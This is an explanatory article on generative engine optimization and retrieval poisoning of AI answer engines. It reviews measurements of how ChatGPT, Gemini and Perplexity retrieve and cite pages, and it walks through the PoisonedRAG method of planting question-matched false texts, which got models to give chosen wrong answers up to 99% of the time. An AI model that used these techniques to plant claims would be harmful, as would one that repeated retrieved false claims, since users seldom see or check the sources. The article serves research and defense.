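# Generative engine optimization and adversarial manipulation of retrieval-augmented answers

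## How answer engines choose sources and where they can be influenced

An answer engine is an AI system that searches for sources and writes one answer from them, usually with links. Examples include ChatGPT with search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. Most answer engines use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds documents for a question and passes them to a language model to write the answer. RAG lets a model answer questions about events after its training, and the links let readers check the sources. RAG also gives anyone who controls one of the documents some control over the answer.

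Marketers have built a business around generative engine optimization (GEO), which is work meant to get a page cited, or a brand or claim mentioned, in the answers of answer engines. Security researchers study a hostile version called retrieval poisoning, in which an attacker adds or alters documents that a RAG system may retrieve, to make it give the answer the attacker wants. Both depend on planted pages, which are pages, posts or comments that someone publishes to steer an AI answer, whether their content is true or false.

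### One question, step by step

A guide for website owners that Google (2026) released on May 15 uses the example of a person who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. Google explains that its model generates several related queries at once, such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a similar process, in which ChatGPT typically rewrites the question into one or more targeted queries and may send narrower ones after the first results. Because of this query rewriting, anyone who plants a page has to match the queries the engine generates.

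The searches an answer engine runs are hard to predict. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about US home internet to a small model behind ChatGPT 13 times. It wrote about four queries per question and kept 43% of the user's words. In 28% of the queries, it added a brand the user had not named. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7%. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, recorded traffic from the ChatGPT website and found that the number of queries depends heavily on the model, with 1.06 per answer for GPT-5.3 Instant and 11.82 for GPT-5.4 Thinking. When users asked in Chinese, about two thirds of the GPT-5.3 Instant runs searched in English only, so an English page can shape a Chinese answer.

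Some questions trigger no search. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, looked at 80 real prompts to ChatGPT and found that it ran searches for 18 of the 23 commercial ones but only 2 of the 55 informational ones. The sample is small, and Tannenbaum works for a company that tracks brands in AI answers, but the result suggests that commercial questions are unusually exposed to manipulation through search results.

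The answer engine then runs the queries against an index, a stored collection of pages that a crawler has fetched. To appear in Google's AI features, a page must be in Google's index and eligible to be shown with a text snippet. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its search crawler to access their sites. Meeting either condition doesn't guarantee that a page will appear in the results.

Ranking comes next, and there are two basic methods. Keyword ranking rewards words that the query and the page share. In the standard formula, BM25, each query word *w* contributes

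IDF(*w*) × *tf* × (*k*₁ + 1) / (*tf* + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × *L*))

Here *tf* is the number of times the word occurs on the page, *L* is the page's length divided by the average length, and IDF(*w*) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. With the constants that Tannenbaum uses (*k*₁ = 1.5, *b* = 0.75) and a page of average length, one occurrence multiplies the weight by 1, three by 1.67 and ten by 2.17. The multiplier never exceeds 2.5, so stuffing a page with more keywords soon adds little.

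The other method compares meanings. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meaning. Software then measures the angle between the query's list **q** and the page's list **d** by cosine similarity:

cos(**q**, **d**) = (**q** · **d**) / (|**q**| × |**d**|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the query "remove weeds without chemicals" is (4, 3), a page on pulling up dandelions by hand is (3, 4), and a page on mower prices is (0, 5). All three vectors have length 5, so each score is divided by 5×5 = 25. The dandelion page scores (4×3 + 3×4) / 25 = 0.96 and the mower page scores (4×0 + 3×5) / 25 = 0.60. The dandelion page scores higher even though its title shares no word with the query.

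The retriever passes the *k* highest-ranked documents, called the top-k, to the model. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that sorts the candidates again. Laboratory studies often set *k* at 5. Live engines consult more pages. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited 3.

How a live engine ranks sources is mostly hidden. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's ranking correlated only weakly with similarity of meaning (0.20) and even less with keyword score (0.08). Of the pages ChatGPT retrieved, 97% were absent from Google's top 50 for the same queries, so its ranking was not taken from a public search engine. Google says its own AI features rely on its core ranking systems, so a page that does well in AI Overviews may never be retrieved by ChatGPT.

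Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches links. All 22,315 URLs that ChatGPT cited in the replay came from its search results. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 949 uncited pages with cited rivals for the same queries. They attributed 65.5% of the citation failures to a mismatch between the page's information and the query, and 23.6% to technical problems such as text that the software could not extract.

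A citation is a link to a page, while a mention is the appearance of a brand or claim in the answer's text. In 46% of cases where ChatGPT named a brand that was not in the question, Chen and Koudas found no supporting page among the citations. Models name well-known brands from what they learned in training.

### Two gates

A planted page has to get through two gates. The engine must retrieve it, and the model must adopt its claim:

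P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted given retrieved)

Suppose people ask the lawn question 100 times, and a page praising an invented weedkiller reaches the model in 30 of those runs. If the model recommends the product in 60% of those 30 runs, then 18 of the 100 answers recommend it (0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18). An experimenter who pasted the page straight into the model's input would have reported 60%, while one who only checked whether the page turned up in the search would have reported 30%.

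Planting more pages raises the chance that at least one reaches the model. If five pages each had an independent 30% chance, at least one would reach the model 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). But near-copies match the same queries, so their chances are not independent and the real gain would be smaller.

The formula also assumes that the claim has no other way into the answer, which is true for an invented product but not for a real brand. In the 34,960 observations Tannenbaum analyzed, GPT models mentioned the tracked brand in 2.8% of answers when neither the brand nor its website appeared in the visible search. The rate was 49.0% when the answer cited the brand's website but no search query had named the brand. If the weedkiller were a real product that the model recommends 3% of the time anyway, the total would be 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.03 = 0.20, and planting would account for about 17 of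 those 20 percentage points.

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a success rate can mislead when it is tested at only one gate. The study took seven published methods for promoting a product by adding text to its listing, most of which had earlier been tested with a guaranteed place in the model's input. It put the altered listings back into an Amazon product index and ran a real search. About a fifth of the listings that had ranked tenth fell out of the first ten results. A fixed command to the model, which had looked like the strongest method, did worst in this search. Only 59% of its listings stayed in the first ten, because the extra text diluted their match with the query. End to end, methods that optimize strings of characters against the model's internals succeeded less than 2% of the time, while the success of the effective methods fell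 by 13.8% on average. The exact figures apply only to one 8-billion-parameter model and one shopping dataset. The effect can also go the other way, since a reranker on its own raised success by 16.5% on average.

Most laboratory studies report an attack success rate, the share of target questions for which the system gives the attacker's chosen answer. Many count any response containing the attacker's words as a success, which can overstate how often the system adopts a false claim, because a response may quote the claim in order to reject it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, added one false passage per question to a document store and asked 100 questions. The false answer appeared in 60 responses, but a second model judged that only 35 responses endorsed it.

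The first factor is a frequency, so measuring it takes more than one screenshot. Jiang and colleagues ran 80 questions 20 times each on two ChatGPT models. Between 41% and 45% of the candidate pages for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs, and fewer than one in ten appeared in 14 or more.

### GEO, search engine optimization and poisoning

Search engine optimization (SEO), the older practice, tries to move a page up a ranked list of links, while generative engine optimization (GEO) aims for a place in the answer itself. *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) sorts GEO tactics into three groups: changes to a page's content, off-site work to win coverage and reviews on pages that the engines retrieve, and technical work such as setting crawler permissions. GEO overlaps heavily with SEO, and Google tells site owners that SEO practice still applies to its AI features and that they don't need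 to create special AI files or rewrite pages for machines. How well any GEO advice works still has to be measured.

The biggest change is for the reader. Tian and colleagues cite an analysis of 68,879 Google searches in which 1% of users who saw an AI summary clicked a source in it, while 15% of those who saw no summary clicked an ordinary result. As a result, hardly anyone who receives a planted claim sees the planted page or can judge it by its look, author or neighbors.

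GEO and retrieval poisoning act on the same two probabilities. The ranking formulas have no term for honesty, which is the difference between a consultant who adds true statistics to a client's page and a fraudster who invents a product.

Retrieval poisoning differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse them. A poisoned page contains false claims, which the model uses as evidence while doing its normal task, so it gets a wrong result. Prompt injection uses hidden instructions in a page that are meant to replace that task. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the two. Yin and colleagues trained a small filter that caught nearly all the promotional insertions in their tests, but the distinction matters for defense because an ordinary false product review contains no command for such a filter to find.

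Claims can also enter answers through training. Developers train models on text from the web, so a model can learn a claim that appears on enough pages and repeat it without a search.

A false document in a company's document store can affect answers as soon as the software has computed its embedding. On the web, a crawler must first fetch it, which can take minutes or weeks. Removal is about as quick if no copies survive elsewhere, because later answers can't use the page once the operator drops it from the index. Finding the page is harder, because an engine that consults 26 pages and cites 3 may not link to the one responsible. Tran and colleagues review tracing methods that test how an answer depends on each retrieved document, but these need access to the system's records.

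Hidden instructions also arrive and disappear with the page, unless they plant a note in the lasting memory that some AI agents keep. Such a note can affect later sessions after the page is gone.

Text on a web page can influence a model through training only after a developer trains a new model on it and releases that model, usually months later. Deleting the page then has no effect on models already in use. The developer has to retrain without the text or train the model to counter it. Training also affects retrieval. Chen and Koudas found that when ChatGPT's model recommended a brand from memory, it included that brand in its searches in 67% of cases, compared with 11% otherwise.

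### Who can write what the engine reads

Studies grant the planter very different powers, and a success rate obtained with one kind of access may not carry over to another.

Most laboratory work on RAG assumes that the attacker can write directly to the document store. Tran and colleagues describe the usual version as insert-only, meaning the attacker can add documents but cannot read or delete existing ones. An employee who can edit a company wiki has this kind of access. The attacker doesn't have to wait for a crawler, and the system often doesn't check a source's reputation, so little stops an attacker who can guess the question from getting a document retrieved.

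Anyone can register a domain and publish a page, but the page must then be indexed and outrank competing pages to be cited. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) reports that official, news and specialist sites received 79% to 88% of the citations from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. A new personal site initially falls outside most of these categories.

The third route is user-generated content, meaning posts, comments and edits that ordinary account holders can publish on sites such as Reddit, Wikipedia or Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. The planter needs only an account and benefits from the platform's standing, though moderators can delete the post. Engines differ in how often they cite such pages. Reddit alone supplied 13% of Gemini's citations in the home-internet data of Chen and Koudas. ChatGPT often retrieved Reddit threads and gave them to the model but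 rarely cited them; their odds of being cited were less than a third of those of other pages at the same rank.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can compute which words will change its output. An attacker with black-box access can only ask questions and look at the results, and this is the only access outsiders have to a commercial engine.

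### Narrow queries and data voids

A narrow query is one with few relevant pages, so a planted page has little competition. Researchers who study conventional search engines call the extreme case a data void.

When few pages cover a subject, a new page is more likely to be retrieved and to influence the answer. Suppose a system retrieves five pages per question (*k* = 5). If the web holds only two relevant pages, a third will be retrieved almost regardless of quality. If it holds 500, the new page must outrank at least 496 of them. Once retrieved, a false claim on a thinly covered subject is less likely to appear alongside a page that contradicts it, and the model has learned little about the subject in training that could counter the claim. If the question is about a fictitious product invented last week, there are no honest sources to retrieve.

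The best measurements come from Chen and Koudas's second set of questions, about software from small vendors for architecture and construction firms. Answering from memory, the model behind ChatGPT named the tracked vendors for 2% to 16% of the questions, compared with 61% to 72% for the large internet providers. Websites with more overall authority were cited more often in the internet market, but authority made no difference among the small vendors. Third-party pages mattered far more. When an answer cited a third-party page that named a vendor, the odds that ChatGPT also named the vendor were 39.7 times as high among the small vendors and 4.2 times as high in the internet market. For a vendor that would otherwise appear in 3% of answers, those multipliers correspond to appearing in about 55% of answers in the small-vendor market and about 12% in the internet market.

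These results are associations, and nobody planted content to produce them. The market was also not a true information void, since the engines cited 3,895 different websites in answering the 55 questions about it.

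## The GEO benchmark of 2023 and later tests of its advice

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2023) named generative engine optimization in *GEO* and ran the first large test of it. The paper appeared as a preprint in November 2023 and at KDD, a data-mining conference, in 2024. Its main result was a gain in visibility of "up to 40%", which marketers often quote as a promise of ranking high in ChatGPT. Martinez (2026), who reviewed 45 GEO studies in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, argues that the figure describes something much narrower.

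### The experiment

The researchers collected 10,000 queries from nine sources, including real Bing and Google searches, essay questions from All Souls College in Oxford, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and queries written by GPT-4. About 80% were requests for information, and the rest were searches for a particular website or something to buy. For each query, they took the text of Google's top five results, gave it to GPT-3.5 Turbo and asked for an answer with a citation after every sentence. Then they picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it, and generated the answer again with the other four pages unchanged. The main results come from 1,000 of the queries.

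In the experiment, the page's owner controls one page in five, and that page is always included in the model's input. Few of the queries were narrow, since each already had five pages that Google ranked highly.

The paper compares nine ways of rewriting a page. Three add quotations, statistics or references to other sources as evidence. A fourth, keyword stuffing, repeats words from the query. The other five mostly change the style, making the text more fluent, simpler, more authoritative, more technical or richer in rare words.

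To score a page, the researchers measured how much of the answer cites it, giving earlier sentences more weight. They called this the position-adjusted word count. For a page *c*, it is

visibility(*c*) = Σ [words(*s*) × e^(−pos(*s*)/*N*)] / words in the whole answer

The sum runs over the sentences *s* that cite the page, pos(*s*) is the sentence's place in the answer, and *N* is the number of sentences. Pages cited in the same sentence split its words equally. The researchers then rescaled the page scores to add up to 100% for each answer.

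For example, an answer might have four 20-word sentences, with the first citing page A, the second and third citing page B, and the fourth citing page C. The sentences' weights are e^(−1/4) = 0.78, e^(−2/4) = 0.61, e^(−3/4) = 0.47 and e^(−1) = 0.37, which add up to 2.23. Page A gets 0.78 / 2.23 = 35%, page B gets (0.61 + 0.47) / 2.23 = 48%, and page C gets 0.37 / 2.23 = 17%. A and C support the same number of words, but A scores about twice as high. The researchers did not test on users the formula's assumption that readers pay more attention to early sentences.

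### What "up to 40%" means

Pages scored 19.3% on average before rewriting. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41%. Statistics raised it to 25.2%, more fluent prose to 24.7% and references to 24.6%. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. GPT-3.5 also rated each citation on qualities such as relevance and influence, and the best method raised these ratings by 28%. GPT-3.5 rewrote the pages, wrote the answers and graded them, so any bias toward its own style could affect every step.

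These numbers measure how much of an answer's text cites a page that the model has already received. They don't measure the share of answers that changed, and they don't show that more people will visit the page or that an engine will find it more often.

The scores in an answer add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. In a second test, the researchers rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, the score of the page that Google ranked fifth rose by 115.1%, while that of the page ranked first fell by 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics produced a similar pattern, but making the prose more fluent changed little. If the first page had started with 30% of the answer and the fifth with 10%, they would have ended with about 21% and 22%. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this as a chance for small publishers to compete with large companies. However, a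 page ranked fifth on Google is already doing well, and the experiment did not test pages ranked much lower, such as fiftieth.

The researchers also tried the methods on Perplexity with 200 queries. They couldn't choose which web pages Perplexity would read, so they uploaded the texts as files. Adding quotations raised the average score from 24.1% to 29.1%. Perplexity is a commercial product, but the pages were again guaranteed to be among its sources. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure how rewriting affects search rankings, but argue that the effect was unlikely to be large.

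The benchmark also did not check whether the added evidence was true, so an invented statistic could earn the same score as a real one. In one example, about robots replacing workers, the rewriting model inserted a figure of 70% growth, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

### C-SEO Bench and competition between pages

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the 2023 methods on a wider range of material, with 1,921 queries and about 16,000 documents. Its two tasks were recommending products (retail goods, video games and books) and answering questions (general web questions, news and debates). The researchers left out keyword stuffing and added two methods of their own. One combined the earlier techniques in a single rewrite, and the other placed a short summary for the model at the top of the page. GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered from a fixed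 list of documents, and the researchers measured how many places the rewritten document moved up or down in the answer's order of citations.

With GPT-4o-mini, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject gave a statistically significant gain. The summary moved retail products up by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and the combined rewrite moved retail products up by 0.18. No method helped with question answering, and none helped with Claude. Some methods lowered rankings. For example, adding statistics, the second-best method in 2023, moved pages down by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates. The researchers tested only gains for significance, but the loss on web questions is about seven times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

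Moving an unaltered page to the top of the model's input brought its citation forward far more than rewriting the page did. In retail, the gain was 2.77 places, nearly eight times the best result from rewriting.

Puerto and colleagues reasonably argue that their findings don't contradict the 2023 paper, because a page can fill more of an answer without being cited earlier in it. Their claim that the 2023 paper's position-adjusted scores support their own result is less convincing, because those scores still rose from 19.3% to 27.2%. The newer models may also explain part of the difference between the two papers' results.

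The researchers then had more and more of the competing pages adopt the same method. For the two methods that had worked, the average gain shrank steadily and approached zero when every page used them. This is expected, because pages that all improve equally keep the same relative positions. Each seller may still have a reason to join in, since those who don't will fall behind as others rewrite their pages. The dilution depends on competition, so it would do little to weaken a planted page on a narrow query, where there are few competitors.

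### FAQ blocks and Simpson's paradox

Chen and Koudas tested GEO advice without altering any pages. A monitoring platform sent the same commercial questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from June 24 to September 21, 2026, and collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the answers concerned US home internet, and the other 14,850 concerned the market for small software vendors. Chen and Koudas downloaded the cited pages and recorded features that consultants often recommend, such as a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box, author information, and structured data, which labels a page's contents for machines.

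Across the home-internet pages, all of these seemed to work. Pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations, and the figures for summary boxes, authors and structured data were 20.9%, 14.9% and 7.5%. But popular websites use such features more often, and engines cite popular websites more for other reasons. Chen and Koudas therefore compared each page only with other pages on the same website, using a model of the form

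log₂(1 + citations) = website level + effects of page features + remainder

After the researchers controlled for everything a site's pages have in common, including the site's fame, pages with an FAQ block received 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimates for summary boxes (+6.9%), authors (−4.6%) and structured data (−5.3%) were not significant either.

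This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data vanishes or reverses within each group. FAQ blocks appeared on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of websites and on 23% in the least-cited quarter. The table applies those two shares to two websites of 100 pages each, with invented citation counts.

| | Pages with an FAQ block | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Popular website | 43 pages, 95 citations each | 57 pages, 100 citations each |
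| Obscure website | 23 pages, 19 citations each | 77 pages, 20 citations each |
| Both together | 66 pages, 68.5 citations on average | 134 pages, 54.0 citations on average |

FAQ pages do 5% worse on each website but 27% better overall, because a larger share of them belong to the popular site. A consultant who looked only at the overall result in the bottom row would mistakenly recommend FAQ blocks to everybody.

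Pages whose text matched the questions more closely in meaning did get more citations than others on the same website. Chen and Koudas put each feature through five robustness tests, and two passed them all: how well a question matched the page's title, and how well it matched the page's best-matching paragraph. A page one standard deviation better on paragraph match had 15.5% more citations than others on its site, and one that much better on title match had 14.1% more. The effects were larger on third-party pages (25.7% and 23.6%), but on the internet providers' own pages neither feature passed every test. The title made no difference to ChatGPT's citations, probably because ChatGPT rewrites the question before searching.

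The matching paragraph typically sat almost halfway down the page, so it didn't have to be at the top. Matching was much more closely related to which questions a page was cited for than to how often those citations recurred.

### Retrieval explains more than page features

Together, the page features explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT citations among pages of the same website. Day-to-day chance explains little of the rest. Citation counts from odd and even days correlated at 0.82, and Chen and Koudas estimate that chance accounts for only about 10% of the variation.

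They found a better predictor by replaying the questions through ChatGPT's API, which lists the pages each search returns. How often a page appeared in these replays, and how often it was in the top five, explained 32% of the variation (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%). When the researchers shuffled the replay results among pages of the same website, the figure fell to 0.05%.

A page's text still matters despite the gap between 32% and 2.8%, because it affects which pages the engine retrieves, and so part of its effect is included in the 32%. Some of the link between retrieval and citation is also automatic, since ChatGPT cited only pages that its searches had returned. Even so, a publisher who knows everything on a page can predict little about its citations without knowing how the engine searches. That knowledge also goes out of date. The replays, run after the 90 days, explained 42%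 of the variation in citations from the last days but only 14% from the first two weeks.

Among pages at the same position in ChatGPT's search results, those with the recommended features were still no more likely to be cited. FAQ blocks and structured data were associated with slightly lower odds of citation. ChatGPT often retrieved comparison pages, but their odds of being cited were about a third of those for other pages.

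### Source order and brand names

Chen and Koudas switched off search to test how the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini choose among pages they have already received. They gave each model eight real sources for each of 100 questions and rotated the order so that every source appeared once in every position. ChatGPT's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such effect. ChatGPT's preference for its top search results is therefore partly due to the order in which it receives them, and any experiment that always puts the test page in the same position will confuse the effects of position and content.

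Another experiment tested how brand names affect the models' choices when the facts stay the same. The researchers wrote product profiles of equal length, attached one outside excerpt to each, and asked the models to choose three of five products, with the brand names either shown or hidden. For ChatGPT's model, showing the names changed the choices 2.1 times as much as repeating the prompt did. For Gemini's, it changed them 3.3 times as much. The publishers' names mattered less. On ChatGPT's model, the cable company Spectrum reached the top three 33 percentage points less often with names shown, while Google Fiber gained 12 points and Loopio, a small software vendor, gained 16.

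In another version, the prompt stated that the names were random and carried no information, but the same profile still reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another. A model's prior, or what it has already learned about a brand, can thus help or hurt a product whatever its page contains, so making a model aware of a brand may not be enough.

The prior also affects which pages ChatGPT cites. Among pages of equal rank, the odds of citation were 1.6 times as high if ChatGPT's model had named the page's website when answering the same question without search. Websites the model had named supplied 47% of ChatGPT's citations. That share fell to 25% when the citations were compared with websites the model had named for a different question, so a few famous sites don't fully explain the overlap.

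### Little-known vendors and large brands

The pages that ChatGPT's model retrieves largely create its ranking of small software vendors, but they matter much less to its ranking of large internet providers. From memory, the model ranked the large providers fairly consistently. A single score per brand predicted the order of 75% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing, and adding search barely changed that. For the small vendors, the same method predicted only 64% of pairs from memory and about 80% with search.

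The findings about content also held in this market. FAQ blocks were associated with 22.5% more citations when comparing pages across websites, but 1.9% fewer when comparing pages within the same website. Each standard deviation of closer title match was associated with 26.4% more citations, nearly twice the figure for home internet. This association also passed all five tests on the vendors' own pages. Retrieval explained 30% of the variation and page features 10%, but the difference was not statistically significant with only 629 pages.

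How obscure a vendor is also depends on the model. These vendors rarely appeared in the answers ChatGPT's model gave from memory, but they appeared in Gemini's answers to 60% to 96% of the questions. A page that supplies information one model lacks may therefore have to compete with what another model has already learned.

### Limits of the evidence from live engines

Apart from the controlled experiments, these results are associations. Comparing pages within a website controls for what they share, but the pages can still differ in unmeasured ways. Pages with more links from other websites received more citations, but Chen and Koudas counted the links after the citations appeared, so the citations may have attracted some of the links. Their crawler got usable text from only 63% of the URLs cited in the home-internet answers, and the questions came from work for companies that use the monitoring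 platform.

The models, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, were small, and a larger model might be less sensitive to order or names. Relying on API access also limited the study. Perplexity's API returned no citation in 96% of its home-internet answers, so the study provides little evidence about Perplexity.

To measure how well an API can stand in for the ChatGPT website, Jiang and colleagues also put their 80 questions to the API and to Google. Together, the API and Google turned up only 28.3% of the pages the ChatGPT website cited with GPT-5.3 Instant, and 26.2% with GPT-5.5 Instant. They turned up about half of the cited websites. General patterns from API studies, such as the value of matching the question, may well hold for ordinary ChatGPT users, but a list of the particular pages the API cites probably won't.

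### Why fixed sources test only the second gate

When researchers give a model its sources directly, they skip retrieval and measure only how often the model cites each page. A rewrite can raise that rate and still make the page less visible. Suppose a page reaches the model in 30 of 100 runs and the model cites it in half of those, giving 15 citations. A rewrite raises the citation rate to 60% but removes some of the words people search for, so the page reaches the model in only 24 runs. Citations fall to 14.4, but researchers who supplied the sources themselves would measure a 20% improvement.

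In *SAGEO Arena*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found similar losses when they restored the search step. They built a collection of 171,003 web pages, used a keyword retriever, a reranker and GPT-5-mini to write the answers, and applied ten rewriting methods to pages that had previously reached the model. On average, rewriting the body text made a page 9% less likely to appear in the first 20 search results, 16% less likely to stay in the top ten after reranking, and 6% less likely to be cited. One cause was that rewrites removed words people had used in their searches, as when "eating" became "alimentary routines".

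The table compares the rewriting methods that Aggarwal and colleagues, Puerto and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues all tested. The units differ, so only the direction and rough size of the effects are comparable.

| Method | Share of answer text, fixed sources (2023) | Places gained in retail, fixed sources (2025) | Places gained on web questions, fixed sources (2025) | Citation rate, full search (2026) |
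|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations | +41% | +0.06 | 0.00 | −7% |
| Statistics | +31% | −0.07 | −0.53 | −4% |
| Fluent prose | +28% | +0.06 | +0.03 | −1% |
| References | +27% | −0.01 | +0.03 | −4% |
| Technical terms | +18% | +0.05 | +0.01 | −6% |
| Simple language | +14% | +0.03 | +0.02 | −4% |
| Authoritative tone | +10% | +0.11 | −0.04 | −3% |
| Rare words | +6% | +0.09 | −0.07 | −8% |

The losses in the last column may be somewhat too large. Kim and colleagues chose pages already in the top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but couldn't bring a new one in. With a retriever that compares meanings, the average loss at the search stage was 2% instead of 9%. Rewriting only the title, description, headings and structured data made pages 22% more likely to reach the first 20 results. However, the researchers built their retriever to search those fields separately, and a commercial engine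 may treat them differently.

Rewriting a page can still raise its rank in current engines once they have the page. In *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands in unusual product categories and published six pages for each, one original and five rewritten by different methods. They gave the links to ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok and asked for a ranking. The page rewritten with CORE, a method that revises a text repeatedly until a model ranks the product higher, came first for 76.3% of the brands on ChatGPT, 67.5% on Grok and 66.3% on Gemini. The original page came first for at most 10% of the brands on each engine.

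These are large effects on strong models, but the test conditions favored the methods. The researchers had tuned CORE partly on ChatGPT's rankings, and all five methods rewrote the product descriptions and also the customer reviews, which an honest seller can't change. On ChatGPT, with all prices equal, CORE's success rate ranged from 73.8% to 93.8% depending on the order of the links. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the text directly, usually ranked CORE's version last. An automatic checker flagged all 80 of the rewrites that added statistics, because they contained numbers that the product specifications didn't support.

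Publishing pages on the live web also doesn't test retrieval if the researcher gives the model the links. When Kong and colleagues gave ChatGPT only the brand's main page and left it to open the product pages itself, CORE's success rate fell from 76.3% to 46.3%. Whether ChatGPT would have found the brand without any link remains unknown.

Martinez reviewed 45 studies and found no technique with a proven, lasting effect across platforms on whether engines find a page. The most direct field evidence comes from Watanabe and Nakayashiki, who studied visits to a website after its owner optimized some of its pages for answer engines. Visits from ChatGPT rose 5.7-fold overall, but visits to the pages left unchanged also rose 3.5-fold, because more people were using ChatGPT. After adjusting for that growth, they estimated that optimization had multiplied visits by 1.82. A placebo test, which repeated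 the analysis using false dates for the changes, could not rule out chance.

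## PoisonedRAG and the number of false texts needed in the laboratory

GEO studies measure how much of an answer can come from one page, while security researchers measure how many false documents it takes to replace the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, added five false texts per question to document stores holding millions of legitimate ones, and later papers start from that number. The researchers had no knowledge of the retriever, but they got eight language models to give their chosen wrong answer on 88% to 99% of the questions.

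### The attacker's goal and its two conditions

The attacker starts with a list of *M* questions and picks a wrong answer *Rᵢ* for each question *Qᵢ*. In the paper's running example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the chosen answer is Tim Cook. The attacker can add *N* texts per question to the document store *D*, but can't read the store or put questions to the model. If Γ stands for all the planted texts together, the attacker wants to choose Γ so as to maximize

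success rate = (1/*M*) × Σ 1[answer(*Qᵢ*, top-*k*(*Qᵢ*, *D* ∪ Γ)) = *Rᵢ*]

Here *D* ∪ Γ is the store after planting, and top-*k* picks the *k* texts in it that best match the question. 1[…] equals 1 if the model gives the chosen answer and 0 otherwise. Because the formula includes the search, the success rate measures retrieval and adoption together.

An attacker who can't see inside the model can't solve this problem directly, so Zou and colleagues replaced it with two conditions that each planted text should meet. The retrieval condition requires the text to be similar enough to the question to be among the top-k texts retrieved. The generation condition requires the model to give the attacker's chosen answer when given only that text as context.

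The two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question is easy to retrieve, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues solved this by building each text from two parts, one that matches the question and one that states the false claim. GPT-4 wrote the claims, each about 30 words long, and usually met the generation condition in one to three attempts.

In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the retriever and uses the question itself as the matching part. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's parameters and computes which words bring the text closest to the question. This computation took about 26 seconds per text. Neither version needs access to the language model that writes the answers.

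When the researchers planted only the questions, the retriever always found them, but the attack succeeded for just 2% to 6% of questions. When they planted only the claims, it succeeded for 69% of questions in one test set and 57% in another, because the retriever missed many of the texts. In the third set, the claims were similar enough to the questions that the attack succeeded for 100% of them.

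### Five texts among millions

The questions came from three standard benchmarks: Natural Questions, with a store of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia; HotpotQA, with 5,233,329 texts from Wikipedia; and MS-MARCO, with 8,841,823 texts from web pages found through Bing. The researchers drew 100 questions with short factual answers from each and had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to every question. The retriever, Contriever, which compares meanings, passed the top five texts to the model. Before the researchers planted any false texts, the system with Google's PaLM 2 answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly, respectively.

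The table gives the black-box success rates with five planted texts per question.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97% | 99% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 93% | 92% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95% | 98% | 91% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 94% | 89% |
| Vicuna-13B | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| Vicuna-33B | 91% | 96% | 89% |

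Knowing the retriever's parameters made little difference because the black-box texts already filled 96% and 100% of the top-five places on the two Wikipedia sets and 89% on MS-MARCO. White-box success rates ranged from 91% to 99% on the Wikipedia sets and from 74% to 93% on MS-MARCO.

Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the chosen answer appeared anywhere in the response. When they checked the Natural Questions responses by hand, the black-box success rate for GPT-4 fell from 97% to 92%. Some planted texts set the false claim in an alternate universe, and GPT-4 repeated that detail before giving the true answer.

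Five planted texts make up about one in 536,000 of the 2,681,473 texts in Natural Questions and about one in 1.8 million in MS-MARCO. But the model receives only five retrieved texts, and in Natural Questions an average of 4.8 of those were planted, so the attacker controlled 96% of the text the model received.

The retriever scores each text against the question separately. Adding a million texts about football doesn't lower the score of a planted text about OpenAI, and it lowers that text's rank only if some of them match the question better. A larger store therefore makes the attack harder only if it contains more texts that closely match the question. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a store of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, nearly eight times the size of the Natural Questions store, and black-box success rates were still 94% to 100%.

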